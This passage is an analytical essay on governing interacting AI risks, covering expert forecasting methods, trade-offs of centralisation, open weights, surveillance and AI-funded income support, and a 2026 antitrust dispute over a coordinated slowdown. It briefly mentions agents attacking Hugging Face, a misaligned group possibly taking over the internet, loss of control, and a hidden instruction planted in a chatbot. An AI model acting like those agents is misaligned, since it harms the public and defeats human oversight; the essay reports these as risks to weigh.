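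Cross-impact analysis has been tested against real projects at least once, in *Validating Cross-Impact Analysis in Project Risk Management* (Bañuls, López-Vargas and colleagues, 2016). Two executives at an engineering consultancy chose 13 events that affect a project, such as clear requirements and delivery on time, and estimated their probabilities and links. The researchers then compared the model with 22 projects that the company carried out over the following year. Given only the four events that precede a project, the model got 6.35% of its forecasts about the other nine wrong.

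That is a good result. If these projects resembled the company's earlier ones, always predicting the more common outcome would have been wrong about a third of the time. But the executives had company records and more than 20 years of experience with similar projects, while experts on AI and society have no comparable record to learn from. The comparison also used finished projects, so whoever judged whether the requirements had been clear may already have known how the project ended.

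Forecasts of single events have a somewhat better record. In the Delphi technique, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. Koessler and Schuett describe a 30-year test on the US mental health profession, in which participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur. The result doesn't show that they could have judged how one scenario would affect another.

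Good judgments also take time. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that interviews for part of a medical model about the oesophagus took about two months, with a two-hour session every two weeks. Ten experts may provide much less information than ten independent opinions. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) illustrates this with simulated estimates based on a British project on floods, which can damage energy, water and telecoms networks at once. The combined probability was lower when the calculation allowed for the similarity of estimates within each group of experts than when it was a simple average.

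AI could make large panels cheaper. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) combines simulated experts with cross-impact balances, and adds shocks to explore extreme events that human panels may neglect. But if one language model plays all the experts, they are likely to share its errors, so their agreement would be weak evidence.

Assessments of AI risks should use a published multiplier only if data support it. A claim that mass unemployment makes political unrest "2.5 times as likely" looks like a measurement but may be one person's impression. Experts can still use such judgments to identify which links between risks matter most, provided they show the results for a range of values.

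### Data that would help

Testing even one judgment requires many cases. Suppose one expert estimates that AI firms block a tax in 30% of regions with large job losses, and another estimates 50%. In ten such regions, they would expect three and five blocked taxes, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 100, they would expect 30 and 50, and the result would probably show who was closer. If a fifth of all regions have large job losses, researchers would have to follow about 500 regions to find those 100.

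Statistical offices could start by collecting yearly figures on job losses, trust in public authorities and chatbot use, using the same methods in several hundred regions. Researchers could then see whether trust fell before or after jobs disappeared. To estimate how job losses and chatbot use interact in affecting trust, they could compare trust in regions with high job losses, heavy chatbot use, both or neither.

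A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so surveying one region could not detect an effect of that size, but averaging results from 100 regions might. Heavy chatbot users may also differ from other people in ways that affect trust. Staggered releases of chatbot features would help researchers account for those differences, and AI companies could supply usage figures for each region without identifying any user.

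Experts can help now by recording their probabilities, their judgments of each link, and the date by which they expect an answer. Officials who keep these records could learn within a few years which experts judge interactions well, even before there are enough regional data to estimate the interactions directly.

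## Measures that reduce one risk and raise another

The measures officials choose to address interacting risks can also do harm. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) collected cases in which American efforts to protect health and the environment created new dangers. For example, controls on air pollution produced hazardous solid waste, and bans on dangerous chemicals led to riskier substitutes. The risk that a measure is meant to reduce is the target risk, and one that it creates or increases is a countervailing risk. Choosing between them is a risk trade-off. Simpson and colleagues treat responses to climate change as a source of risk because those responses can also do harm.

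Scoring each risk separately hides such trade-offs. In the region's invented risk register, harm from autonomous AI scored 2 × 4 = 8 and concentration of power scored 3 × 3 = 9. Suppose the officials now allow only one firm to run AI agents in public services, because one firm is easier to supervise. The probability rating for autonomous AI falls from 2 to 1, and the probability rating for concentration of power rises from 3 to 4. The new scores are 4 and 12, both below the 15 at which the region takes special measures. The register records both changes, but not that the same decision caused them. One department can take full credit for the improvement while another has to deal with the side effect.

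People can also use countervailing risks as an excuse to do nothing, since almost every measure has some side effect. In the 1990s, American environmentalists similarly worried that a focus on risk analysis held up regulation, according to Esty's *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of Graham and Wiener's book. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency removed risk from the agency's guiding principles, reportedly at the request of environmentalist leaders. But a countervailing risk is only a reason to compare it with the risk the measure reduces. A measure that prevents $10 million of expected losses and causes $6 million elsewhere still has a net benefit of $4 million, before subtracting its own cost.

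### Centralising AI development

A government could merge the leading developers' work into a single project to limit misuse and racing. The project could spend longer on safety tests without losing customers to a rival, and thieves would have fewer places from which to steal a dangerous model. But whoever controlled the project would have no domestic rival with comparable AI. Competition may also make AI safer, an argument that Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* attributes to the EU's antitrust chief.

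Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does is 4.9% per year. Merging them into a single, equally careful project would lower this to 1%, a reduction of 3.9 percentage points. If a seizure of power through the project would be as bad as a loss of control, the merger is worthwhile only if it raises the annual chance of a seizure by less than 3.9 points. If a seizure would be three times as bad, the limit is 1.3 points.

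Nobody has measured any of these probabilities. Giving courts, parliament and outside inspectors a veto over the project's decisions could make a seizure less likely, if these checks work against people who want to evade them. A merger in one country would also leave the race between countries in place.

### Publishing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it behaves. If a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model. The developer can no longer raise the price, withdraw the model or add a hidden instruction like the one in the covert chatbot experiment. Independent researchers can also study the model without the developer's permission.

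However, people who download a model can remove its safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests about weapons, ban a user or correct a fault quickly, but it can't do this for downloaded copies. Most of the benefit of releasing a model for download comes from its many ordinary users, while a few people could do most of the harm. If five million people download a model and one in a million wants to build a biological weapon, the danger depends on how much the model helps those five people.

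The case for open weights is stronger for a model that writes campaign texts than for one that can plan a biological attack. General-purpose models may be able to do both, so a developer can't always publish the harmless ability without the dangerous one. The developer could delay publication until others have prepared defences, but it would then keep its power for longer. Open weights also spread power less widely than the number of downloads suggests, because serving a large model to millions of people still requires expensive data centres.

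### Surveillance against dangerous uses

If AI helps small groups build weapons, governments will want to use surveillance to find these groups before they attack, and AI makes surveillance easier. Bales points out that facial recognition allows video surveillance on a previously impossible scale, and that AI can infer facts about people's mental health from their social media posts. Governments can use the same abilities to enforce repressive laws or identify protesters.

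Even when surveillance is used honestly, it can flag far more innocent people than attackers, because attackers are so rare. Suppose software monitors ten million people, ten of whom are planning an attack. It flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. The police then have nine real suspects among roughly 10,000 innocent people. Investigating everyone flagged would use up a lot of response capacity, and the files on the innocent people would remain.

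A later government could also use those files for other purposes, just as the Nazis used the radio stations they took over. Narrower surveillance reduces this danger but protects against fewer threats. Companies that sell DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences without learning much about a customer's politics, whereas a system that reads everyone's chatbot conversations would reveal a great deal. But screening DNA orders does not protect against cyberattacks.

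### Income support from AI profits

Taxing AI profits to support people who lose work would ease the hardship of job displacement. It might also reduce political extremism, since the Nazis gained more votes in the German cities that cut health and welfare spending most. But citizens could come to depend on taxes from a few AI companies, a concern Kulveit and colleagues raise in their paper on gradual disempowerment. Suppose a region spends $1 billion a year on support, and its largest AI firm pays $300 million of that in taxes. Whenever parliament considers a rule the firm dislikes, the firm can threaten to leave, which would cut the support budget by 30%.

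A reserve would weaken the threat. With $3 billion saved, the region could replace the firm's contribution for ten years. The form of support also matters. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's proposals include capital accounts and wage insurance. Capital accounts could give people their own assets, which a later parliament may find harder to take away than a monthly payment, although the assets would lose value in a crash. Wage insurance usually replaces part of the difference between an old wage and a lower new one, so it does little for people who find no work.

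No country pays most of its citizens from AI profits, so the political effects of doing so are conjecture. People without support would also depend on others, whether relatives, charities or whichever employer would still take them.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing down together

AI companies could also remain separate but agree to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a group could be able to take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

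His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this even if others did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would continue to train new models throughout.

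The second step is legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly might count as one. Amodei therefore wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The government would not have to take part in the talks. Senators had already tried to add a narrow exemption to that year's defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

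Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Amodei's call on the day it appeared and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that cooperation with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun weeks earlier.

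*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains how these public statements became the basis of a lawsuit. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, and asked to represent paying users of the companies' chatbots nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and an injunction. Without citing any leaked documents, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew of the legal risk.

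Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the companies may set the pace by private agreement. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer even warned that AI could kill everyone if such agreements determine how safe it has to be.

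It is uncertain whether companies would slow down on their own. In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs cite the statement as an early sign of coordination, but it is also evidence that companies find it hard to slow down alone. OpenAI did, however, shelve GPT-6.1 Astra that September.

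Many critics suspected that the companies wanted protection from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but says that Amodei's company is winning the race and should not set the pace. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

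The critics and Amodei may have meant different exemptions. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, whereas Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Letting companies exchange reports of dangerous incidents would restrict competition much less than letting them agree on release dates.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism. Such an accord does little to relieve the competitive pressure that the employees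 described in July.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which collects antitrust experts' views on whether cooperation to slow AI needs a legal exemption. The most common answer was that it doesn't, but guidance from the authorities would help. The Justice Department and the FTC can already tell companies how they view a specific plan. One expert said that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred that the government regulate AI developers in advance. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination without clear rules would lead to a slippery slope.

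One expert objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because authorities could then excuse other restraints for whatever goals were popular at the time. The expert cited a 1978 case, National Society of Professional Engineers, in which the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The precedent is a serious obstacle for companies that want to defend a joint slowdown in court.

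The Chamber's article names no respondents and gives no count, so it is better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold each view. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies can do more joint safety work under existing law than the debate suggests. If he is right, they may need new legislation only for the most restrictive agreements, such as a shared limit on how fast they develop AI.

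In November, Amodei outlined such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and govern the pace of development. If a law set the pace, companies would not have to agree on one, and voters could hold the government responsible for it. Large companies could still lobby for limits that suit them. Amodei also admits that his own strategy involves a trade-off, because leading gives a safety-minded company more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

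### Measures against several risks at once

Other measures might reduce several risks together. Bales conjectures that it would help to focus on limiting the concentration of power, because it played a central role in his paths to catastrophe, and to protect society's capacity to reflect on problems and cooperate in solving them. The oil studies give some support to the first idea, and the effect of distrust on Covid-19 vaccination supports the second. This evidence doesn't show how much a particular policy would reduce harm from AI.

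Strict antitrust enforcement limits the power of AI companies but makes it harder for them to cooperate on safety. Waiving antitrust rules so that they can cooperate weakens that limit on their power.

Spare capacity in institutions helps even against harms that nobody predicted. In the invented stress test, another $10 million in reserve would have covered all three emergencies, even if officials hadn't known which would happen. The best evidence comes from English hospitals, which had little spare capacity when the pandemic began. But spare capacity costs money even in years without emergencies, and a repressive government could use spare police capacity against its opponents.

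Using different models and suppliers protects against faults that only one of them has, and makes it harder for one company to coerce a public service. Gorbett and colleagues found that the protection against shared errors was small in their tests. The protection against outages and political pressure is plausible, but nobody has measured it. More suppliers also give attackers more targets, and helping weaker companies catch up could intensify the race between AI companies.

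All of these measures are open to the objection that they are too vague for anyone to be held to account. A minister can describe almost any spending as an investment in resilience, and nobody can prove that it failed, whereas a missing bioweapon filter is plainly a failure. Governments could answer the objection by turning each broad aim into a specific commitment, though people can satisfy the wording of a commitment and still defeat its purpose (the examples are invented):

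| Aim | Commitment that outsiders can check | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the concentration of power | No company supplies more than 40% of the AI in public services | Two suppliers secretly have the same owner |
| Protect public debate | Chatbot companies publish all instructions on political subjects | A company trains the bias into the model instead |
| Keep spare capacity | The region can pay for and staff three listed emergencies at once | Two departments count the same ten experts |
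| Use different suppliers | Every public service runs on its backup AI for one day a year | Both systems use the same data centre |

An auditor who knows about these evasions can look for them. Trust is harder to turn into a commitment, because a survey can measure it but no single agency controls it. Parliament could instead require agencies to publish their mistakes within a week, and use the survey to check whether this raises trust.
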